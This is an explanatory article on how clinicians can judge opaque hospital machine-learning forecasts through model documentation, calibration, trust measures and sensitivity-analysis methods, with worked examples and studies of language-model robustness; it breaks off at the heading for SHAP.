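# Sensitivity Analysis and Model Documentation for Clinicians Who Rely on Machine-Learning Forecasts They Cannot Audit

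## Why can't clinicians audit the forecasts they are given, and what would well-placed trust look like?

Many hospitals run machine-learning models inside the electronic health record, the software that holds patients' charts. Each forecast from these models estimates one patient's risk, at one moment, of an outcome such as death, transfer to intensive care or sepsis (organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection). Nurses and doctors have to decide how far to act on the forecast, but they can rarely audit the model by inspecting its code and data or testing it on enough patients whose outcomes they know. Two kinds of tool are meant to make up for this. Sensitivity analysis measures how a model's output changes when its inputs are changed. Documentation, such as a model card, briefly describes what a model does, on whom its developers tested it and where it fails.

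One forecast that clinicians receive is the Epic Deterioration Index, made by the health-record software vendor Epic Systems. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) describes its use at Stanford Hospital. Every 15 minutes, the model uses 31 clinical measures from the patient's record to produce a score from 0 to 100. Higher scores mean a higher predicted risk that the patient will need the rapid response team, move to intensive care, go into cardiac arrest or die in hospital. When the score reaches 65, the software alerts the patient's nurse and physician and instructs them to hold a short structured meeting and work through a checklist of possible causes. They should consider preventive measures, but no particular action is compulsory. The hospital chose 65 after a local test in which precision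 and recall were both 20% at that cutoff. The alerts caught about one escalation of care in five, and only about one alert in five preceded an escalation, so the nurse and physician must judge whether each alert is correct.

Epic's sepsis model works in a similar way. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested its second version at three Boston-area hospitals. Its score also runs from 0 to 100 and rises with risk, but it is not a probability, so a score of 30 does not mean 30 in 100 such patients will develop sepsis. Each health system chooses the score that triggers an alert, which prompts the clinician to consider starting treatment. The same score can mean different things in different places. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary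 Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied the model at four US health systems, each of which had tuned it to its own patients. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have had to set the threshold at 14 and Emory Healthcare, in Georgia, at 37. At those thresholds, a score of 30 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory.

### Four obstacles to an audit

The most obvious obstacle is the vendor's secrecy. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, a comparison of deterioration scores at Michigan Medicine, notes that Epic had not publicly shared the details of its index's structure, parameters or training, whereas anyone can look up how to compute NEWS, the early warning score of Britain's Royal College of Physicians. Gallo and colleagues identify the Epic index as an ordinal logistic regression, a fairly simple kind of formula, but the facts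 available are not enough for a clinician to work out the score by hand. The vendor also does not report how well the index performs by race, ethnicity, age or sex, according to *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, a study of eight hospitals in the American Midwest.

Even a published model can be too complex to read. In a logistic regression, each input has a weight, so a reader can see which inputs count for most. The first version of Epic's sepsis model was a logistic regression. The second is a set of gradient-boosted trees with 66 features. The training software builds a series of small decision trees, fits each one to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. The effect of a fast heart rate then depends on the patient's other values, so there is no single weight to look up. *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko,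 Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) quotes an intensive-care clinician from an earlier interview study who wanted to "know the equation to know what the weights are". A boosted-tree model has no equation that would satisfy this clinician. The second version is harder to read, but Wong and colleagues found it more accurate than the first at every site.

A clinician who cannot read the code could still compare forecasts with patient outcomes, but one doctor sees too few cases to judge a model this way. Suppose a doctor follows 300 hospital stays in a year. At the 3.3% sepsis rate that Tuttle and colleagues found, about ten of those patients will develop sepsis. If the model flags six of the ten, its estimated sensitivity is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 26% to 88%, so the model could be poor or very good. By comparison, Wong and colleagues had 227,091 encounters, 7,401 of them with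 sepsis.

Outcomes also become a less reliable measure of a model's accuracy once staff act on its alerts. The standard research definition of sepsis counts a patient only if someone has taken cultures and given antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can help cause the patient to be counted as a sepsis case. Wong and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the model's measured accuracy, though sepsis rates at their sites did not change when the new version came in. Measured accuracy can also be too low, because a patient whom staff rescue after a deterioration alert counts as a false alarm.

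Clinicians also have little time to audit forecasts. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, the protocol for a study of Epic's index, describes physician teams with 12 patients on average and 20 at most, who spend most of the day rounding across many units and read the record on mobile devices. A new score every 15 minutes adds up to 96 per patient per day, or more than 1,100 for a team with 12 patients. Physicians under pressure decide quickly even when they have nothing else to attend to. For *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023) had 32 physicians in Vienna judge the survival chances of 59 critically ill patients from their charts, with a computer's advice, in a single sitting of up to four hours. The median physician spent a little over three minutes on the first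 patient and two and a half on the last.

Vendors can disclose how their models work, developers can choose simpler models, and hospitals can pool their patients' outcomes, but a nurse would still have no time to audit a forecast during a shift. In *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, Kelly (2026) proposes that the vendor produce the evidence, the health system's governance staff and clinical safety officer verify it, and the clinician rely on the output under agreed conditions. This works only if the health system verifies the evidence, and Wong and colleagues write that hospitals commonly adopt sepsis tools without validating them internally.

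### What a user can know without an audit

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that covers systems from autopilots to paper mills, divides what a person can know about an automated system into purpose, process and performance. Purpose is why the designers built the system and whether its present use falls within what they intended. Process is how the system works and whether its algorithm suits the situation. Performance is the system's past and current record at the user's task. For a sepsis score, purpose includes the intended patients, process includes the measurements that raise a patient's score, and performance includes the share of alerts that prove true.

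A model card mainly describes the model's purpose and its performance on the patients the developer tested. Sensitivity analysis examines the model's process, but only by observing its responses from the outside. Neither shows how the model performs on the clinician's own ward; finding that out requires local validation.

Lee and See point out that a user who understands a system's process can estimate its performance from it, which helps if the user has understood correctly and misleads otherwise. Kelly separates intrinsic trust, which grows when a model's output fits clinical reasoning, from extrinsic trust, which rests on evidence that the model works, and argues that extrinsic trust should decide whether a hospital deploys it. Clinicians seem to want both. For *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed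 psychologists at a Danish online clinic about a model that predicts which treatment a new patient needs. The psychologists found the model easier to trust when they could see the reasons for and against a prediction, but they trusted it only for low-risk work such as screening before an interview, and they asked for continuing data on its performance.

### Discrimination and model calibration

A model's performance has two parts that are easy to confuse. The first, discrimination, is the model's ability to give higher scores to patients who will have the outcome than to those who will not. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. For example, if two patients who developed sepsis had scores of 70 and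 30, and three who did not had scores of 50, 20 and 10, there are six possible pairs of one septic and one non-septic patient. The septic patient has the higher score in five of them (the exception is 30 against 50), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means the ranking is perfect.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score were halved, it would stay at 0.83, even though any probabilities a clinician read off the scores would be halved too. Model calibration measures whether predicted probabilities agree with observed frequencies. If a model assigns a 20% risk to each of 100 patients and 20 of them have the outcome, it is well calibrated at that level. If only five do, it overstates the risk fourfold, and a hospital that treats everyone above 15% will treat many people needlessly. Bakumenko and colleagues make this point about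 thresholds, and add that a high AUROC is no substitute for accurate probabilities. Good calibration does not guarantee discrimination either. In a hospital where 3.3% of patients develop sepsis, a model that gave every patient a 3.3% risk would be perfectly calibrated overall but could not distinguish patients who will develop sepsis from those who won't.

A model with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when the outcome is rare. Tuttle and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.86 across 31,951 hospital stays, of which 1,049 involved sepsis. At an alert threshold of 25, the model flagged 62% of the stays with sepsis, about 650, and 12.4% of the nearly 31,000 without it, over 3,800. Only 14.5% of the flagged stays therefore involved sepsis, or about six false alerts for every true one.

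That calculation uses one score per stay, the highest in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest of the whole stay. Clinicians see the scores as they arrive, hour by hour. When the researchers judged the model that way, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each score, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and false alerts rose to 24 for each true one. The fall may be so steep partly because they tested an untuned version of the model. Wong and colleagues, with locally tuned versions and a 12-hour horizon, still found 0.75 to 0.85. Even so, a clinician who has read only "AUROC 0.86" in a document will expect the model to perform better than it does in hourly use.

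### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, so it can differ from reliance, which is a behaviour. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their account, beliefs about the system shape trust, trust shapes an intention to rely on the system, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Workload, self-confidence or lack of time can stop a nurse who trusts a score from ever opening it. A doctor who doubts a score may still follow it because hospital policy leaves little choice.

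In the Vienna experiment, physicians' stated trust in the software was a poor measure of how much they relied on it. At the end of the session they rated their trust at a median of 4 out of 10, yet the software's advice had moved their estimates considerably. The software had two interfaces that gave the same advised probabilities, but only one displayed reasons for the advice. When Laxar and colleagues later asked the physicians to recall how far they had trusted each interface, those who remembered gave the one with reasons a median of 7 and the other a 4, although they had followed both to about the same degree. Physicians who reported more trust did tend to move further towards the advice (a correlation of 0.56).

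Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and a system's real capability. Overtrust exceeds that capability and leads to misuse, while distrust falls short of it and leads to disuse. Trust calibration differs from model calibration. A doctor who knows that a model's risks run four times too high, and discounts them accordingly, has well-calibrated trust in a badly calibrated model. Lee and See also want trust to be specific, changing with the system's function and the moment. For example, the developer of Epic's sepsis model considers scores from the first hour unreliable if the patient has no blood count yet. At the University of Michigan, 30% of the encounters with sepsis met the sepsis criteria within that hour.

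According to *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, a direct assessment of trust calibration requires independent evidence of how well the system performs, so asking users about their trust is not enough. That study had no such evidence and relied on users' own opinions of whether their trust was well placed. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review, 11 of 57 studies reported that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence.

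### Four cases of reliance

The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following a forecast when it is right and setting it aside when it is wrong. Clinicians can fail by accepting a wrong forecast or rejecting a right one.

| | Clinician follows the output | Clinician rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Output is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

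An average trust score cannot show which of these cases is occurring. Suppose two clinicians both rate their trust in a model at 7 out of 10 and follow it in 80 of 100 yes-or-no decisions, and the model is right in 80 of the 100. One clinician follows it in exactly those 80 and overrules it in the other 20, getting every case right. The other follows all 20 wrong outputs and 60 of the right ones, getting only 60 cases right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that neither trust ratings nor the frequency of agreement reveals whether people relied on the right advice. The participants in 20 of those experiments were novices, so the methods have been tested little on professionals.

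One weakness of the table is that a clinician who follows correct advice may already have held that view. Many experiments therefore record a first judgement before showing the advice, and look at the cases where the two differ. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out two measures for these cases. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first judgements that people correct when the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is the share of correct first judgements that people keep when the advice is wrong. Someone who always follows the advice scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second.

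Probabilities don't fit this scheme well. If forecasts of 20% are accurate, about one in five patients who receive them will deteriorate, so a single deterioration doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. Only the outcomes of a group of patients can show whether such forecasts are too high or too low, which is another reason a clinician at a single bedside gets so little feedback.

### Weight of advice

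For probabilities, researchers often measure how far a person moves towards the model:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (model's output − first estimate)

A doctor first puts a patient's risk at 20%, sees a forecast of 60% and settles on 40%. The doctor has moved 20 of a possible 40 points, so the forecast's weight is 0.5. Ignoring the forecast would give a weight of 0, and adopting it would give 1. If the first estimate equals the forecast, calculating the weight would mean dividing by zero, so researchers drop the case.

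*An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer* (Bruun, White and colleagues, 2022) used the measure with 283 palliative-care clinicians, who estimated the chance that patients in five written cases would survive two weeks. Everyone received the same advice, but half believed it came from an algorithm and half believed it came from another clinician. The average weight was 0.44 for the supposed algorithm and 0.31 for the supposed colleague. Such averages can hide how individuals behave. Physicians in the Vienna experiment tended either to dismiss the advice or to move about halfway towards it. The median weight was 0.33, but in 30% of cases they did not change their estimates at all, and in the rest the median was 0.5.

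Giving a model's forecast a high weight is good only when the model is right. Moving from 20% to 40% halves the doctor's error if 60% of similar patients have the outcome, but introduces a 20-point error if the true figure is 20%. The weight advice deserves depends on who is the better judge. For equally good judges, *Effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (2015) gives a benchmark of 0.5, which means averaging the two estimates. Bruun and colleagues had told the algorithm group that the tool was as accurate as a doctor or nurse, so the group's weight of 0.44 was close to that benchmark.

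A clinician with well-placed trust in a sepsis score would vary how much weight they give it. They would give it almost none in the first hour without a blood count. They would give it more for a patient who comes to the emergency department with an infection caught outside the hospital, where Wong and colleagues think the model works best, and less for a complicated patient in the second week of a stay.

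## How can a closed model be tested by changing its inputs?

A hospital that cannot read a model's code can still give the model a patient's values, change one of them and see how far the forecast moves. This kind of sensitivity analysis needs only a way to submit inputs and read outputs. Engineers and scientists used it on computer models of rivers, nuclear plants and economies long before hospitals had machine-learning forecasts. In *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis*, Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) argue that methods for explaining machine-learning models are forms of sensitivity analysis, and that machine-learning researchers reinvented some of them under new names. They distinguish local analysis, which examines a single point such as one patient, from global analysis, which varies all the inputs together over their whole range.

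A small invented model can illustrate the main methods. It forecasts a patient's risk of deterioration, in percent, from three yes-or-no inputs:

f = 5 + 10L + 5B + 20LB + 4A

L is 1 if the patient has high lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen), B is 1 if blood pressure is low, and A is 1 if the patient is over 75. Otherwise each is 0. The term 20LB is an interaction because it adds 20 points only when a patient has both high lactate and low blood pressure. The model can give eight different forecasts.

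| | Normal lactate | High lactate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blood pressure, 75 or under | 5% | 15% |
| Normal blood pressure, over 75 | 9% | 19% |
| Low blood pressure, 75 or under | 10% | 40% |
| Low blood pressure, over 75 | 14% | 44% |

Someone testing the model from outside sees only these percentages, not the formula. Eight runs are enough to see the model's output for every combination of its three yes-or-no inputs. A model with 31 such inputs would have more than two billion combinations, so testers have to choose which changes to try and how to summarise the results.

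### One change at a time

The simplest method changes one input and leaves the rest alone:

effect of an input = f(patient as recorded) − f(same patient with that input changed)

Changing one input shows how far a single patient's forecast would move if that value were different. The patient with all three risk factors has a forecast of 44%. With normal lactate the forecast would be 14%, a fall of 30 points. With normal blood pressure it would be 19%, a fall of 25, and with a younger age 40%, a fall of 4.

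These three effects add up to 59 points, although the patient is only 39 points above the baseline of 5%. The extra 20 points come from the interaction, which disappears if either lactate or blood pressure becomes normal, so the sum includes it twice. Starting from a patient with no risk factors gives the opposite error. Adding high lactate, low blood pressure or older age alone raises the forecast by 10, 5 or 4 points, which makes 19 and leaves out the interaction altogether. One-at-a-time effects therefore depend on the starting point, and a clinician should not read them as shares of the forecast. (SHAP, a method in the next section, divides the 39 points so that the shares do add up.)

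Real clinical models may contain many interactions. In *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies*, Yan, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) trained a flexible model on the records of 245,614 Scottish patients to predict falls, and used its behaviour to find 221 candidate interactions among 58 predictors. Adding all of these to a conventional statistical model improved its discrimination only slightly, from 0.805 to 0.811 on a scale like the AUROC's. An interaction can strongly affect one patient's forecast even if it hardly changes accuracy across a population.

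### Curves for one patient and for many

Lactate is really a number, and changing it once from "high" to "normal" hides what happens in between. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve moves one input through a range of values while the patient's other values stay as they are:

ICE curve for patient i at value v = f(v, patient i's other values)

The curve shows how one patient's forecast depends on the input over its whole range. It can reveal a threshold above which risk jumps, or a plateau where further increases make no difference. In the three-input model, each lactate curve has two points. For a patient over 75, the curve rises from 14% to 44% if blood pressure is low and from 9% to 19% if it is normal.

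Partial dependence is the average of these curves over a group of patients:

partial dependence at value v = average over all patients i of f(v, patient i's other values)

This describes a population. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, a primer for clinical researchers (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), puts the question it answers roughly like this: if everyone had this value, what would the model predict on average? Suppose that 10 of every 100 patients have low blood pressure, independently of their lactate. High lactate adds 30 points to the forecasts of those 10 and 10 points to the forecasts of the other 90. The average effect is (10 × 30 + 90 × 10) ÷ 100, or 12 points, although no patient has an effect of 12. A doctor who saw only the average would underestimate lactate's effect by 18 points in the patients with low blood pressure, who are at highest risk.

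The average can even hide an effect completely. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013), which introduced ICE curves, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which one input raised the outcome steeply in about half the cases and lowered it just as steeply in the rest, depending on another input. They fitted boosted trees, the type of model behind the second version of Epic's sepsis score. The partial dependence curve was nearly flat, as if the input hardly mattered. The individual curves formed two groups, one sloping up and the other down.

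Individual curves also reveal interactions that a tester did not know to look for. If an input acts independently of the others, its curves all have the same shape and differ only in height. If the curves cross or spread apart, the input's effect depends on something else about the patient. Padmanabhan and colleagues drew these curves for a heart disease model they had trained on about 1,200 patients. One input was ST depression, a change in the heart tracing during exercise that suggests poor blood supply. On average, predicted risk rose steeply once the depression passed 2 millimetres and levelled off at about 70% beyond 3 millimetres. But some patients' curves climbed steadily and others were U-shaped. The primer warns that noise or overfitting can also produce such differences, so crossing curves justify investigation but do not prove that the patients really differ.

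### Shuffling an input

The methods so far show how much the forecast moves, but they don't show whether the movement makes it more accurate. Permutation importance does. The tester takes a set of patients whose outcomes are known, shuffles one input among them at random so that each patient gets someone else's value, and measures how much worse the forecasts become. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define it as a ratio:

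permutation importance = average error with the input shuffled ÷ average error with the input intact

Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy across a population depends on one input. It is the ratio of the model's error after that input's values are shuffled among patients to its error before. A ratio of 1 means shuffling makes no difference, and a ratio of 2 means the error doubles.

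For the three-input model, suppose that the eight kinds of patient are equally common and that the model is perfectly calibrated. Error is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for patients who deteriorate and 0 for the others. Before any shuffling, the average error is 0.138. It can't be zero, because even a perfect risk estimate of 44% can't be used to tell which 44 patients in 100 will deteriorate. Shuffling lactate gives half the patients the wrong value and shifts their forecasts by 10 or 30 points, which raises the average error to 0.163, or 1.18 times the original. The ratio is 1.12 for blood pressure and 1.01 for age.

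Permutation importance can disagree with the one-at-a-time method. If a model added 10 points to the forecast of every patient in an even-numbered bed, changing a bed number from even to odd would move the forecast by 10 points. Shuffling the bed numbers would leave the average error unchanged, because they are unrelated to the outcome. A hospital would want to know that the model is sensitive to an input that doesn't improve its forecasts, and it would need both tests to find out.

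Permutation importance also needs reliable outcomes, which are hard to get on wards where staff already act on the alerts.

### Shares of variance

Forecasts differ from patient to patient, and variance measures how widely they spread. Sobol indices, which carry the name of the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divide the variance among the inputs and their interactions. They describe a population and require no outcomes. There are two for each input:

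first-order index of L = Var(E[f | L]) ÷ Var(f)

total index of L = E[Var(f | B, A)] ÷ Var(f)

E means an average, Var means variance, and the vertical bar means "for a given value of". The first-order index measures how much of the spread lactate accounts for by itself, averaged over everything else. The total index also includes every interaction that involves lactate.

Suppose again that the inputs are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. The eight forecasts in the table then have a mean of 19.5 and a variance of 185.25. The calculation for lactate goes as follows:

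1. Patients with normal lactate have an average forecast of 9.5%, and those with high lactate 29.5%. The variance of these two averages is 100, so the first-order index is 100 ÷ 185.25, or about 0.54.
2. Among patients with normal blood pressure, lactate moves the forecast by 10 points, which is a variance of 25. Among those with low blood pressure it moves the forecast by 30 points, a variance of 225. The average is 125, so the total index is 125 ÷ 185.25, or about 0.67.

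Lactate's total index is about 0.13 higher than its first-order index because lactate interacts with blood pressure. Blood pressure has about the same gap, with a first-order index of 0.30 and a total index of 0.44. Age doesn't interact with either input, so both its indices are 0.02. The three total indices add up to more than 1 because those for lactate and blood pressure both include the interaction.

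A total index near zero tells a hospital that an input hardly affects the forecast, alone or in combination with others, so errors in recording it will rarely matter. But the indices depend on the patients as well as on the model. If only 10% of patients had high lactate and 10% had low blood pressure, while half were still over 75, age's index would rise from 0.02 to 0.16 with the formula unchanged. Age would account for more of the spread in forecasts because lactate and blood pressure would vary less among patients. A ranking of inputs from an intensive care unit may therefore not hold on a general ward that uses the same model.

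These formulas also assume that the inputs are independent, but lactate and blood pressure are related in real patients. A later section covers the errors this causes.

### What-if displays

Clinicians are unlikely to compute Sobol indices during a shift, but they could change one input at a time if the software made it easy. Doctors already do something similar with online risk calculators such as QRISK, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke. A doctor can change the smoking entry and compare the two results. Padmanabhan and colleagues liken ICE and partial dependence plots to such a calculator.

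Josua Krause, Adam Perer and Kenney Ng published Prospector in 2016 as an early attempt to do the same for complex models. It displayed one patient's values alongside the model's prediction. The user could change a value and see how the prediction changed, or look at partial dependence curves for the whole population. The three researchers tried it with data scientists who were improving models that predicted diabetes from medical records, so the trial could not show whether a nurse or doctor would make better decisions with it.

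At the bedside, a what-if display would be most useful for checking whether an alert depends on one doubtful measurement. Suppose the three-input model triggers an alert at 30%, and the patient with the 44% forecast has a lactate result from a sample that sat too long before analysis. Changing lactate to normal lowers the forecast to 14%, so it makes sense to repeat the test. If the doubtful entry were the patient's age, changing it would lower the forecast only to 40%, and the alert would stand. The display shows only how the forecast depends on the model's inputs, so the doctor can't conclude from it that lowering the patient's lactate would reduce the actual risk by 30 percentage points.

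QRISK users type in the values themselves, but a deterioration score inside the health record draws its inputs from the chart automatically. A clinician who wanted to try a different value would have to falsify the record. A what-if display for such a score has to run on a copy of the data, and usually only the vendor or the hospital's technical staff can set that up.

### What a hospital needs from the vendor

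The number of model runs determines what kind of access is needed. The table below assumes a model with 66 inputs, the number of features in Epic's second sepsis model, and a sample of 1,000 patients (or 1,000 pairs of random draws for the Sobol indices). The curves use ten values of each input.

| Method | Describes | Model runs | Known outcomes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One change at a time | One patient | 67 for all inputs | No |
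| ICE curve | One patient | 10 per input | No |
| Partial dependence | Population | 10,000 per input | No |
| Permutation importance | Population | 67,000 for all inputs | Yes |
| Sobol indices | Population | 68,000 for all inputs | No |

A person could type in enough values for one ICE curve, but the tests in all the other rows require a program that submits the inputs automatically. The hospital therefore needs a test copy of the model that accepts invented patients and keeps them out of real charts. The copy should have the same version and local tuning as the model staff use, and the hospital should repeat the tests when the vendor updates the model. The copy should also return the raw score, because "alert" or "no alert" alone would not show that a patient's risk had fallen from 44% to 31%.

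The vendor also has to explain what the inputs mean. A model may use both the latest heart rate and the highest of the past day, in which case changing a single reading should alter both. Deleting a lactate result is different from replacing it with a normal one. Doctors order the test when they are worried, so a model can learn to treat a missing result as a sign of health. A hospital that doesn't know how the model handles missing values can't tell which of these changes it has tested.

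If the vendor refuses this access, the hospital can still use the scores in its own records. It could compare a patient's last score before a lactate result arrives with the first score after it, though heart rate and other values will often have changed in the same interval. Fisher and colleagues used a more systematic method to study how much COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, relied on race and sex. They could not run COMPAS, but they had public records of its scores. They took a class of models that could predict those scores from people's records, and calculated the highest and lowest reliance on race and sex among the models that predicted them well. They concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion assumes that at least one of the well-performing models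 relies on race and sex to the same degree as COMPAS does, which nobody outside the company can check. A hospital could use the same method on a sepsis score, but it would get a range of possible answers rather than the single answer that direct testing would give.

### Changing the words given to a language model

Some hospitals now use large language models to draft replies to patients' messages or to help decide who needs an appointment. These models have no fixed list of inputs to switch on and off, so testers rewrite the text in ways that should make no medical difference and check whether the advice stays the same. Any change in the advice beyond the model's normal variation is a fault, whereas the three-input model was expected to respond to lactate and the test measured by how much.

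Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, ran a test of this kind on GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a medical model, Palmyra-Med. They started with 61 questions from simulated cancer patients and 147 health questions from Reddit, and left out cases where the patient's sex was medically relevant. They altered each message in nine ways. A language model swapped the patient's gender, removed it, made the wording more hesitant or made it more colourful. A simple program added typos, extra blank space or exclamation marks, or changed the text to all lower case or all capitals. The tested models answered the messages, and another language model extracted three decisions from each answer: whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should come in for a visit, and whether they should have a test or referral.

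Language models can give different answers to the same message, so a changed answer does not by itself show that the rewrite caused it. The researchers therefore also ran the original messages several times, and counted only the changes beyond the rate at which those repeat runs differed. The altered messages changed the decision on managing at home about 7 percentage points more often than repeat runs did. For visits and for tests or referrals, the difference was about 3 points. Colourful language had the largest effect on the home-care decision, at 13 points, but even extra blank space changed it 6 points more often.

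Many of these changes reduced care. The models advised staying at home about 5 percentage points more often. They gave that advice when the clinicians' reference answers called for more care about 4 points more often. (MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports a 7 to 9 percent increase in advice to stay at home, but in the paper that is the rate of changed decisions in either direction.) The models' overall accuracy on these messages did not change, so a hospital that checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

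That experiment had no human comparison, and a doctor might also react differently to a patient who sounds dramatic or unsure. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 medical students with four models on 800 original and altered cases. The models were more sensitive than the students to changes in gender and style, but less sensitive to changes in format. The students recommended more care at home and fewer tests when they read a case as a conversation or summary that a language model had written. These versions may have left out or played down clinical details, so the students were not necessarily wrong to change their recommendations.

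*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, collected 7,356 judgements from ten qualified physicians and 226,191 responses from five models on 6,232 versions of clinical cases. No physician saw two versions of the same case. The reference answer was the majority view of three physicians who had read the original. On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the reference 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the physicians. Rewrites that made the patient's language more colourful, often by adding only "really" or "very", lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 16.

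A rewrite can accidentally change the medical content, and a different answer may then be correct. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority decision was the same for both versions.

| | Average change in accuracy after rewriting (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 |
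| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

The physicians' figure overstates their stability, because the researchers chose cases on which the physicians' own decisions were stable. The differences between the models are large and do not have this problem. MedGemma was the most stable of the five models but the least accurate on the original cases, so a hospital can't infer stability from accuracy. Newer models have since replaced all five and would need to be tested separately.

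The errors also ran in opposite directions in the two studies. In *The Medium is the Message*, altered messages led the models to recommend less care. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, the models recommended more unnecessary care than the physicians did, and rewriting often made this worse. The studies used mostly different models, and the earlier one extracted decisions from free-text replies, while the later one asked directly for a yes or no. A hospital therefore can't assume that its own system will recommend too much care, or too little, just because a published test found that another system did.

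Researchers also disagree about which changes are fair. In *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies and judged that only 11 used tests resembling something a clinician might plausibly ask or write. Most of the others used attempts to deceive the model, such as hidden instructions. The reviewers also consider swapping a patient's gender implausible, since no real patient's record changes in that way, and they fault *The MedPerturb Dataset* for doing it. Their objection matters when estimating how often a model will fail in daily use, but much less when checking whether the model uses gender where it shouldn't, because isolating that effect requires a pair of cases that differ only in gender.

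Typos and stray spaces are realistic changes, and a hospital can test their effect without the vendor's help, because anyone who can send the model a message can also send an altered one. Staff could take a few hundred past messages with the names removed, run each one several times unchanged to measure how much the output varies by itself, and then run the altered versions. Clinicians who have not seen the originals should read a sample of the altered messages to check that the medical content is intact.

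## How do LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals explain a single forecast?

LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations all run the model on many altered copies of one patient's data and reduce the outputs to a few numbers or a sentence. They automate a comparison that a nurse responding to an alert has no time to make by hand. The methods differ in which altered copies they use and how they summarise the outputs.

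The three-input model from the previous section, with high lactate (L), low blood pressure (B) and age over 75 (A), is small enough to work through by hand:

f = 5 + 10L + 5B + 20LB + 4A

The patient with all three risk factors has a forecast of 44%, compared with 5% for a patient with none. LIME and SHAP both give each input a number, called an attribution. The 20-point interaction between lactate and blood pressure is hard to attribute because it depends on both inputs.

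### LIME: a simple formula fitted near one patient

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It imitates the model in the neighbourhood of one patient with a formula simple enough to read:

1. The software makes perturbed copies of the patient. In each copy it keeps a random selection of the inputs and switches the rest off, which here means setting them to 0.
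2. It runs the model on every copy and records the forecasts.
3. It gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the real patient: weight = exp(−D² ÷ σ²). A small σ makes distant copies count for almost nothing.
4. It fits a linear formula, g = c₀ + c₁L + c₂B + c₃A, by choosing the coefficients that minimise the sum of weight × (f − g)² over all the copies.

The coefficients c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the explanation. If the model has many inputs, the software limits how many the formula uses, so the user sees a short list.

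The three-input model has only eight possible copies, so LIME can use them all instead of a sample. If D² is the number of inputs that differ from the patient's, each changed input multiplies a copy's weight by the same factor, and LIME's result depends on that factor.

| Factor for each changed input | Lactate | Blood pressure | Age | Formula's forecast for this patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all copies count equally) | 20 | 15 | 4 | 39% |
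| 1/4 | 26 | 21 | 4 | 43.2% |
| Close to 0 | 30 | 25 | 4 | 44% |

With equal weights, lactate's coefficient is 20 points, the average of its effect when blood pressure is normal (10 points) and when it is low (30 points). As the weights concentrate near the patient, only the copies with a single change still affect the fit, and LIME reproduces the one-at-a-time effects of 30, 25 and 4. There is no correct σ, so whoever sets up the software chooses one, and a clinician who sees "20" or "30" beside lactate can't tell from the number which σ was used.

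The last column shows that the formula's result can also differ from the model's forecast. With equal weights, the formula gives this patient 39% instead of the model's 44%, because a linear formula cannot reproduce the interaction. With more weight on cases close to the patient, it matches the model's forecast for this patient but would give a patient with no risk factors −15%. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the software can measure how well the formula fits and show the user the result.

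### SHAP: the average over every order

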